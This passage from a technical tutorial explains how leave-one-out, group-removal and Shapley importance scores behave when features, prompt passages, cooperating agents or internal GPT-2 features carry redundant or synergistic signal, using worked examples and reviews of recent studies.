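This requires one model for each group and one for each pair. König and colleagues use the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it the cooperative impact. In the running example, the overlap is 3.8025 + 3.8025 − 3.9 = 3.705. For $Y = A - B + \text{noise}$, it is 0.0025 + 0.0025 − 0.1 = −0.095, which is negative because the two groups together explain more variance than the sum of what each explains alone.

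The formula leaves out all other groups, which can change the result. For $Z$ and $Q$, it gives an overlap of zero because neither predicts anything without $W$, yet removing both lowers performance by 0.9025 more than the separate removals do. With three identical columns, the formula detects the overlap in any pair, but joint removal of a pair does not. It is therefore worth computing both.

A value near zero can mean that the groups are unrelated or that redundancy and synergy cancel out. In an example from König and colleagues, students gain four exam points for doing the homework and four for studying at least ten hours, and three quarters of students do both or neither. Each feature alone explains a variance of 9 and the two together explain 12, so the overlap is 6. In a second version, doing either one earns the full eight points. Each feature still explains 9 alone, but the two now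 explain 15 together, so the overlap falls to 3. The students' habits are the same in both versions, but the interaction between the features has offset half of the redundancy, and a stronger interaction could reduce the overlap to zero.

The remedy is to fit one more model that adds a function of one group to a function of the other, with no interaction between them. In the second exam, this model explains 12. Putting 12 into the formula gives 9 + 9 − 12 = 6, which is the overlap without the interaction. The interaction accounts for the remaining 15 − 12 = 3.

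Cancellation can also happen without any interaction. Let $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of 0.8 and let $Y = A - 0.5B + \text{noise}$. Then $A$ explains 0.36, $B$ explains 0.09 and both together explain 0.45, so the overlap is zero. It is zero because the two terms that König and colleagues calculate separately cancel. Cross-predictability, the extent to which each feature can predict the other's effect, is 0.8, and twice the covariance of the two effects is −0.8.

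Pairwise scores can also miss signal that needs three features. For example, if the target is 1 when three fair coin tosses give an odd number of heads, no coin or pair of coins predicts the target. Every pairwise overlap is therefore zero, although the three coins together determine the target. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that several established interaction scores also return zero for every pair in this example, while others return values of ±1/4 that mix different kinds of cooperation. They argue that a single signed number per pair cannot represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions at once.

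### Growing a group by its closest correlates

Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest a curve that does not require the analyst to choose clusters in advance. It starts with the LOCO score of one feature. The analyst then finds the feature most correlated with it, removes both, retrains the model and records the joint score. The analyst repeats this, each time adding the feature most correlated with the group, until the group contains every feature. They measure a feature's correlation with the group by canonical correlation, the highest correlation between the feature and any weighted sum of the group's columns.

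In the running example, the curve for $A$ starts at 0.0975, rises to 3.9 when $B$ is added, and reaches 4.9 when $C$ is added. The rise at $B$ is far larger than $B$'s separate score, which indicates that $A$ and $B$ share signal. The rise at $C$ equals $C$'s separate score, so $C$ shares no signal with the others. The final height is uninformative because the curve always ends at the full model's value.

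In the example that Verdinelli and Wasserman plot, $Y = 2W^2Z_1^2 + \text{noise}$. The features $W$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ all have correlations of 0.95 with one another, and the remaining features are irrelevant. For the best predictor, the definitions give these values:

| Features removed | Score | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | 16.3 | 5% |
| $W$ and $Z_2$ | 21.3 | 6% |
| $W$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ | 342.6 | 100% |

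An analyst who stopped after two features would have missed nearly all the shared signal. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are equally correlated with $W$, so the order in which they join is random. If $Z_1$ joins first, the second score is 59.8.

The ordinary score suits this curve better than the normalised one, which divides by the leftover variance. Apart from estimation error, the ordinary score never falls as the group grows, whereas the normalised score can fall because every new column adds to the divisor. Here it would drop from 114 to 86 when the first irrelevant feature is added to the group.

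### Adding groups in sequence

Au and colleagues work in the other direction and build the model up from nothing. Their sequential procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the LOGI of every group and keep the best one, provided that it exceeds a chosen threshold.
2. Try adding each remaining group to the model.
3. Keep the best addition if it improves the loss by more than the threshold, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.
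4. Run the whole search again on many random subsamples and count how often it chooses each group.

They applied the search to their simulation with two nearly identical groups and a third, independent one. In 100 subsamples, the search started with the first near-identical group 46 times and the second 54 times. It always added the independent group next, which lowered the average squared error from 1.2 to 0.2. It added the remaining group in only 15 subsamples, even though the threshold was just 0.001. Groups are interchangeable if each is selected first in some subsamples and they are rarely selected together.

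The pattern is less clear when one twin is slightly better, for instance because its sensor is less noisy. The search may then pick that twin every time and never add the other, making the other look worthless. Running the search again without the chosen twin would show whether the other is worthless or only redundant. The search can also stop too early if two groups predict only in combination, because neither would pass the threshold alone. With ten groups, a search needs up to 55 models per subsample, not counting any cross-validation within it.

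Adding features in random orders reduces the risk of stopping early. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, do this many times and record how much each feature lowers the loss. If two features are redundant, only the first one added helps, whereas a synergistic pair lowers the loss when the second is added. They score each pair from −1 for synergy to +1 for redundancy. When the target was the product of three features, every pair scored about −0.7, so the score can detect three-feature synergy that a measure of pairwise overlap would miss.

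An analyst who has estimated Shapley importance from random orders already has the numbers needed to compute this score. But the formula uses only the shape and direction of the plotted gains, not their size, so a pair that shares very little signal could score as high as a pair that shares nearly all of it. Shamail and McWhite tested the score only on simulated data.

### Splitting the score into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

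Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues measure how much a feature adds to every possible set of the other features, then use the smallest gain, the largest gain and the gain when the feature is alone.

$$\text{unique} = \text{smallest}, \quad \text{redundant} = \text{alone} - \text{smallest}, \quad \text{synergistic} = \text{largest} - \text{alone}$$

The unique part is also called the "two-body" effect, between the feature and the target. The three parts add up to the largest gain, which can be much higher than the ordinary LOCO score. For $A$ in the running example, the unique part is 0.0975, the redundant part is 3.705 and the synergistic part is 0, for a total of 3.8025. When the target is $A - B$, the same parts are 0.0025, 0 and 0.095.

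In their own test, the target is $a_1 + b_1 + c + d_1d_2$ plus a little noise. The model receives $c$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ directly, but it has to infer $a_1$ from $a_2$ and $a_3$, and $b_1$ from $b_2$ and $b_3$. The $a$ and $b$ features have the same correlations except that $a_2$ and $a_3$ have a correlation of −0.5, while $b_2$ and $b_3$ have one of +0.5. The correlations imply these values for the best predictor:

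| Feature | Alone | LOCO | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2$ | 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.313 |
| $b_2$ | 0.25 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.087 | 0 |
| $b_3$ | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0 |
| $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $d_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The near-zero LOCO score of $b_3$ hides a modest amount of signal, almost all of it redundant.

They also analysed about 4.75 million simulated protons and pions, particles that a detector has to tell apart. The scattering angle and the readings of two energy detectors had low LOCO scores because velocity and momentum supply most of the same information. Momentum had little unique value but considerable synergy with velocity, which makes sense because the two together determine a particle's mass.

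The number of possible sets doubles with every feature, so Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues propose a search that adds one feature at a time and stops when a further change could be due to chance. In their datasets, it found the same sets as an exhaustive search. If an incomplete search misses the smallest gain, the unique part comes out too high, as Aghilar and colleagues point out. Their version of the decomposition replaces missing features with background values instead of retraining the model, so it describes what an existing model uses.

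The decomposition can still miss redundancy. In the example with $Y = ZW + \text{noise}$, $Z$ adds 0 alone, 1 when $W$ is present, and 0.0975 when both $W$ and $Q$ are present. The decomposition gives $Z$ a redundant part of zero, even though $Q$ can replace most of $Z$'s contribution. Comparing the largest gain (1) with the ordinary LOCO score (0.0975) would reveal the redundancy.

### Deleting groups safely

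Deleting every low-scoring group at once is the most damaging error. In the running example, deleting both $A$ and $B$ would lose 80% of the explained variance.

The remedy is to delete one group at a time, retraining the model and rescoring all the remaining groups after each deletion, and to stop when the next deletion would reduce performance too much. With ten groups, this takes at most 55 models per data split, the same as the sequential search. The losses from successive deletions add up exactly to the total loss, so the analyst can set a limit for the total. A limit on each step is not enough, since twenty deletions that each remove 0.5% of the explained variance would remove 10% together. The final comparison with the full model should use test rows that were not used to choose the deletions.

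When two groups are interchangeable, their scores differ mostly by chance, so the choice of which one to drop should depend on price and reliability rather than the scores. It can also be worth keeping both in case one source fails.

*When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) used stepwise deletion on 245 correlated features, repeatedly removing those that were least useful according to a random forest. With 25 features left, accuracy was 86.8%, and adding back the other 220 lowered it slightly. The paper also reports that removing certain single features from the full set reduced performance, and concludes that each feature has some unique signal. But if 25 features predict as well as 245, the other 220 cannot have much unique signal, though some may help a particular forest.

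The evidence on step-by-step searches over many columns is less encouraging. *SelectArena* compared 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets and found that search-based methods were slow, unstable and near the bottom for predictive performance. Each method had an hour per experiment, and the benchmark used random selection after a timeout, which may partly explain the poor performance. Some instability is also harmless when features are redundant, because different samples can lead the search to keep different copies of the same signal. A search over ten groups is much shorter than one over hundreds of columns, so the time limit should affect it less.

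### Regrouping by correlation

Another solution is to merge correlated groups before scoring them, so that the signal they share counts towards a single score.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes a procedure for single columns. The procedure standardises the columns, clusters them by correlation and summarises each cluster by its first principal component, the weighted sum that varies most. It then adjusts the clusters until no two components have an absolute correlation above a chosen threshold. The distance between two columns is one minus their correlation, so columns with a correlation of −0.95 count as far apart, even though either could replace the other. Using the absolute correlation would avoid this.

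Keeping all the columns of a cluster is safer than replacing them with a summary computed without the target. When $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of 0.95, their first principal component is proportional to $A + B$. If the target is $A - B$ plus noise, this component is uncorrelated with the target, so replacing the columns with it loses the entire signal.

After regrouping, a high score for the cluster of both weather stations means that the rental company needs at least one of them, but the company can't tell from that score whether it needs both. Reporting each station's LOGO score alongside the cluster's would also show whether it needs both.

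### Which measure answers which question

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* recommends choosing a measure based on the decision it will inform. It suggests standalone value for screening features or finding substitutes when the full set is unavailable, leave-one-out scores for deciding what data to acquire, and Shapley values for dividing credit among measurements of the same thing. The table extends these recommendations to groups and to the checks in this section.

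| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Can I stop collecting this group? | LOGO, with retraining | Valid only while the other groups stay |
| Can I stop collecting several groups? | Joint LOGO of those groups | Separate scores can greatly understate the loss |
| Does the trained model rely on it? | Grouped permutation importance | Depends on how the algorithm divided shared signal |
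| Does it carry signal at all? | LOGI, then joint removal with its correlates | LOGI misses signal that appears only in combination |
| Which single source should I buy? | LOGI | Tune each model separately |
| Do two groups carry the same signal? | Overlap formula and joint removal | Redundancy and synergy can cancel out |
| How should I divide the credit? | Grouped Shapley importance | Changes when someone splits or merges groups |

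## Removing passages, agents or internal features from a language model system

Developers of language model systems also score parts by removing them, but they rarely retrain anything. They delete a passage from the prompt, switch off one of several cooperating agents or suppress a feature inside the network, and then run the same system again. A duplicated part still tends to score near zero, because the existing system can use the remaining copy without a learning algorithm refitting the model.

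The frozen linear model described earlier had no such fallback, because it adds fixed contributions from $A$ and $B$, however similar they are. A language model given the same fact in two passages does not add their effects this way, because once one passage makes the answer nearly certain, the second can raise its probability only slightly.

### Passages in a prompt

Context attribution scores each part of a prompt by its effect on the model's answer. The parts are often passages that a search system has found and placed in the prompt. The leave-one-out score of passage $c_i$ is

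$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X)$$

where $X$ is the question, $C$ is the set of passages and $Y$ is the answer that the model gave with all of them. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only computes how probable the old one is without the passage.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and two passages each give the year. Here are invented probabilities of the right answer for two models. The first can't answer without a passage, and the second learned the year in training.

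| Passages in the prompt | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Either one | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Removing either passage alone lowers the log-probability by 0.02 in both models. Removing both lowers it by 2.91 in the first model and by 0.08 in the second. The difference also appears when either passage is added to an empty prompt, which raises the log-probability by 2.89 in the first model and by 0.06 in the second. This increase is the counterpart of LOGI.

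Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found a similar contrast in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They gave language models six passages with each cybersecurity question. With Qwen3-32B, the passage that the TracLLM method ranked first recovered, on its own, 86% of the accuracy that all six passages added. Removing that passage lost only 25% of the added accuracy, so the other five could supply most of the same help. TracLLM scores a passage by the larger of its standalone gain and twice its removal score, so a duplicated passage can still rank high.

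Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) want repeated text to score near zero. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, they give the example of a traveller who hears the same directions from two people. They would credit the first speaker and give the second almost nothing, because crediting both could suggest that two independent sources agreed. Their score, RISE, measures how much information a part of the prompt provides about the output once the rest of the prompt is known. But they also prove that exact duplicates both get zero under this definition, so the first speaker would lose the credit too. They also state, in another proposition, that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged, which can't be true when the added text copies one of those parts.

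RISE was tested on reading-comprehension questions with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The tests duplicated, paraphrased or overlapped parts of the prompt and counted only cases in which the output stayed the same, so any change in the scores had to come from the scoring method. One test, on 30 examples with overlapping passages, used an index that is high when credit spreads over the overlapping text. The index was 0.84 for a method based on the model's attention weights and 0.014 for removing one part at a time. RISE matched removal to four decimal places, which makes sense because both measure a part's unique contribution, so this test gives no reason to prefer RISE over removal.

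A second test, with duplicates and paraphrases, gave a different ranking. Removal split credit the most (0.73), followed by RISE (0.50) and attention (0.29), possibly because the scores are shares of a total, and when every drop is tiny, small fluctuations determine the shares.

Shares cause another problem when the analyst scores the whole prompt. In one example from Sengupta and colleagues, removal assigned 92% of the credit to the question and 8% to one of three passages. The model can't do much without a question, so removing the question has a much larger effect than removing a passage. An analyst comparing passages should keep the question in place and score only the passages.

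### Pruning with leave-one-out or Shapley scores

Removal scores can also help in choosing which sentences to delete from a long prompt. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small network of 3 million parameters to estimate how valuable any set of sentences is for answering a question. They then computed leave-one-out and Shapley scores from the same network, without retraining it for each set.

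On standard benchmarks, Shapley scores and leave-one-out performed almost equally well. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Shapley scores ranked a supporting sentence above an irrelevant one in 78.4% of pairs, and leave-one-out did so in 77.9%. For the search dataset MS MARCO, both reached 77.3%. In a test with five relevant sentences hidden in a long text, leave-one-out had an average recall of 0.685. Shapley scores reached 0.655 with 50 random orders and needed about 500 to match leave-one-out. The setup favoured Shapley scores, because training had adjusted the network to make those scores rank supporting sentences higher.

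Chen and colleagues constructed an example with duplicates that shows the difference. The question is what the current dose of a painkiller is and who issued it.

| Sentences | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Two giving the new dose | 0 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Two naming the officer who issued it | 0 and −0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| One withdrawing the old dose | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Four irrelevant ones | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |
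| One giving the old dose | −1 | −0.8 |

A system that keeps the five sentences with the highest Shapley scores keeps all the useful ones. If it uses leave-one-out scores instead, it keeps the withdrawal and one sentence with the new dose, then has to pick three more from five sentences that all score zero after rounding. If it picks at random, there is a 40% chance that it drops both sentences naming the officer. Deleting one sentence at a time and rescoring after each deletion would avoid this, as it does for feature groups.

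These scores describe the small network's estimates. They don't measure how the language model that finally reads the sentences would respond to losing them.

### A rule that credits the model's own knowledge

Trinh and colleagues examine whether removal scores can be used to tell if an answer came from the prompt or from the model's training. Their rule for leave-one-out sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total. With $k$ passages, it labels a passage as a source in the prompt if its share is at least $1/k$. Otherwise, it attributes the passage's content to the model's own knowledge. If no score is positive, every passage gets the second label.

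They did not test duplicated passages, but the bridge example shows what would happen. When the prompt contains only the two duplicates, each has half of the total score, and the rule labels both as sources. If the prompt also contains an irrelevant passage that happens to score 0.03, the duplicates' shares fall to 30% each, below the threshold of one third, while the irrelevant passage gets 41%. The rule then labels the irrelevant passage as the source and attributes the bridge's opening year to the model's own knowledge, even for the first model, which can't answer without the passages. If each copy made the other completely unnecessary, both would score zero and get the same wrong label.

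The rule can't distinguish the two models in the example because their leave-one-out scores are identical. One more call with an empty prompt would distinguish them, since the probability of the right answer would be 0.05 in the first model and 0.85 in the second. The paper does use a no-context baseline for two other attribution methods. Setting negative scores to zero also discards information, as truncation did for LOGO.

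Trinh and colleagues tested such labels by fine-tuning three models on a body of cybersecurity text. They paired each of 1,987 questions with three passages from that text and three from text withheld from the fine-tuning. A perfect method would attribute the first three to the model's knowledge and the others to the prompt. All four methods were right about half the time, as random guessing would be, and the best reached 52%.

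This result is less surprising because the test counted only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages. The model needed none of the six passages, so removing one gave little basis for telling them apart. The labels also record where a passage came from, which may not be where the model got its answer, because a model can read a fact from the prompt even when it could have recalled it.

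In the same experiments, the removal-based scores shifted lower after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had put another copy of the information in the model's weights, where editing the prompt cannot delete it.

### Agents with clones

Some systems divide a task among several language model agents with different roles. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares ways of dividing credit among three such agents on 50 medical questions. The agents worked on separate subproblems, the system combined their answers, and a language model graded the result against weighted criteria. The researchers graded all seven combinations of agents to get exact Shapley values. The leave-one-out ranking agreed only moderately with the Shapley ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.575.

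To show the effect of redundancy, they consider three agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any one of them earns the full 14, so the total stays at 14 when one is removed, and each leave-one-out score is 14 − 14 = 0. The Shapley value gives each agent 14/3, or about 4.67. They then give each agent an identical clone on the medical questions. Every leave-one-out score falls to zero, and the rank correlation falls from 0.575 to 0.

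The clone result appears to be calculated rather than measured in a new experiment. Six agents form 63 combinations, but the number of runs listed for exact Shapley values is still seven, and the other methods' results are identical to those without clones. Real clones might not score exactly zero, because they could word their answers differently and the step that combines the answers could react to the repetition.

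Overlap can also arise without clones. In one of the original cases, the three agents had Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0 and leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0. If the third agent adds nothing to any combination, the first agent alone earns 6 points, the second alone earns 14, and the two together also earn 14. The second agent therefore covers everything the first can contribute. This suggests that the agents are redundant, although Jiang and colleagues present the case as a failure of leave-one-out without redundancy.

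A low removal score is poor evidence that an agent is harmless, because a system that copes well without an agent may still be vulnerable to its mistakes. In another medical workflow, one agent assessed risk and a later one recommended the next step. When the researchers removed each agent in turn, the risk agent accounted for 5% of the combined damage. When they inserted false statements instead, its share was 35%. A later agent can presumably redo a missing assessment but may accept a wrong one.

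### Features inside GPT-2

Researchers also remove parts of a model's internal computation. In this work, a "feature" is a pattern in the numbers that the network computes, not a column of input data. These researchers don't retrain a model after removing features, whereas Yu and colleagues retrained their detector on the remaining layer measurements.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an internal state into many features, only some of which are active at once. Some features responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer. To ablate a feature, Munigety subtracted its contribution at the end of the sentence and let the network continue.

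The main measure was the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Ablating a single feature lowered this gap by 0.67 on average when the feature's own name was the answer, from about 3.8, and had almost no effect on other sentences. Ablating several at once gave these results:

| Features ablated | Average gap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
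| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for this task. The results show that the network can usually find the right name without these fifteen features, but they are weaker evidence that other features duplicate these fifteen.

One reason is that accuracy is a coarse measure. With an average gap of 3.71, a feature could contribute a lot without its removal causing an error. A single error in 64 sentences would also produce the drop to 98.4%.

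The fifteen features are also not copies of one another. The ten that Munigety describes in detail belong to ten different names, so most of them are irrelevant to any given sentence. That probably explains why removing all fifteen lowered the average gap by only 0.38, less than removing a single feature did on sentences with that feature's name. The experiment is closer to removing one weather station in each of fifteen cities and checking the forecast for one city at a time than to removing both weather stations.

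Much of the signal may also have remained in place. The fifteen features explain 30.7% of the variation in the internal state, compared with 99.7% for the whole autoencoder. The remaining variation could contain a second copy of the name, or the name could be spread over many features that each hold a different part of it. Later layers can still read the names from their original positions in the sentence. Ablating several features for the same name, first separately and then together, would help distinguish these explanations.

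Munigety also found that rephrasing the sentences reduced the average effect of ablating a feature from 0.89 to 0.42, even though the features responded almost as strongly as before. Other parts of the network may contribute more to the output with the new wording, which would fit the idea of redundant pathways.

### The number of model calls

Leave-one-out needs one call for the complete prompt and one for each part. This takes little compute compared with LOGO, since each call only computes the probability of an existing answer. However, Sengupta and colleagues note that commercial services typically don't provide these probabilities.

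| Scores | Calls for 10 passages | Calls for 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 21 |
| Leave-one-out and every pair | 56 | 211 |
| Shapley, 50 random orders | up to 452 | up to 952 |
| Shapley, exact | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Running the model on each passage alone, and once on an empty prompt, adds 11 calls for ten passages and reveals much of what leave-one-out misses. With agents, each of these tests would require running the whole system. In the three-agent experiment by Jiang and colleagues, one run with its grading took about 14 calls, leave-one-out took 55 and exact Shapley values took 96. With four agents, leave-one-out took 69 calls and exact Shapley values took 207.

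Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using random orders. For ten sentences and values between 0 and 1, 50 orders guarantee with 95% probability only that the sampling error is below 0.49, and 1,000 orders lower that bound to 0.11. Typical errors should be smaller. Their network is fast enough to run thousands of times, but the same procedure would take a lot of computation with a large language model.

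Other methods approximate leave-one-out when a prompt has many parts. AttriBoT reuses earlier computations, scores large blocks before smaller ones and substitutes a smaller model. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, instead fade parts of the prompt out gradually and estimate every score from the model's derivatives in random directions. To reach an error of about $\varepsilon$, their method needs a number of calls proportional to

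$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

however long the prompt is. This holds if the model's response is stable, meaning roughly that interactions among many parts have little effect. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expression is about 215, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The method could save a great deal when scoring thousands of individual words, but not for twenty passages. It also needs access to the model's internals, and an accurate estimate of leave-one-out will still be near zero for duplicates.

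ContextCite gives duplicates more credit. It repeatedly deletes a random part of the prompt, half of it on average, and fits a linear model to the resulting log-probabilities. In the bridge example, the other copy is missing half the time, so each passage would get about 1.46, equal to its Shapley value, before the method's penalty shrinks the scores. As the number of copies grows, each copy's credit falls faster under ContextCite than under Shapley. If any one of five copies were enough to raise the log-probability by 2.89, each would get 0.18 from ContextCite and 0.58 from Shapley.

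*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated calls to the language model by replacing it with a simpler predictor. For each word of the answer, the method finds similar positions in the prompt and predicts what comes next by a vote among the words at those positions. Computing exact Shapley values for this vote takes time proportional to the square of the number of words, rather than exponential time. But these values describe the vote, which may differ from what the language model does.

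For agents, Jiang and colleagues propose having a language model read the record of a single run and work out which agents' statements support each graded point. This took about 14 calls per question, and the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the exact Shapley values. But this method can miss duplicates too. In one case, two agents identified the likely disease, and the analysis credited only the first.
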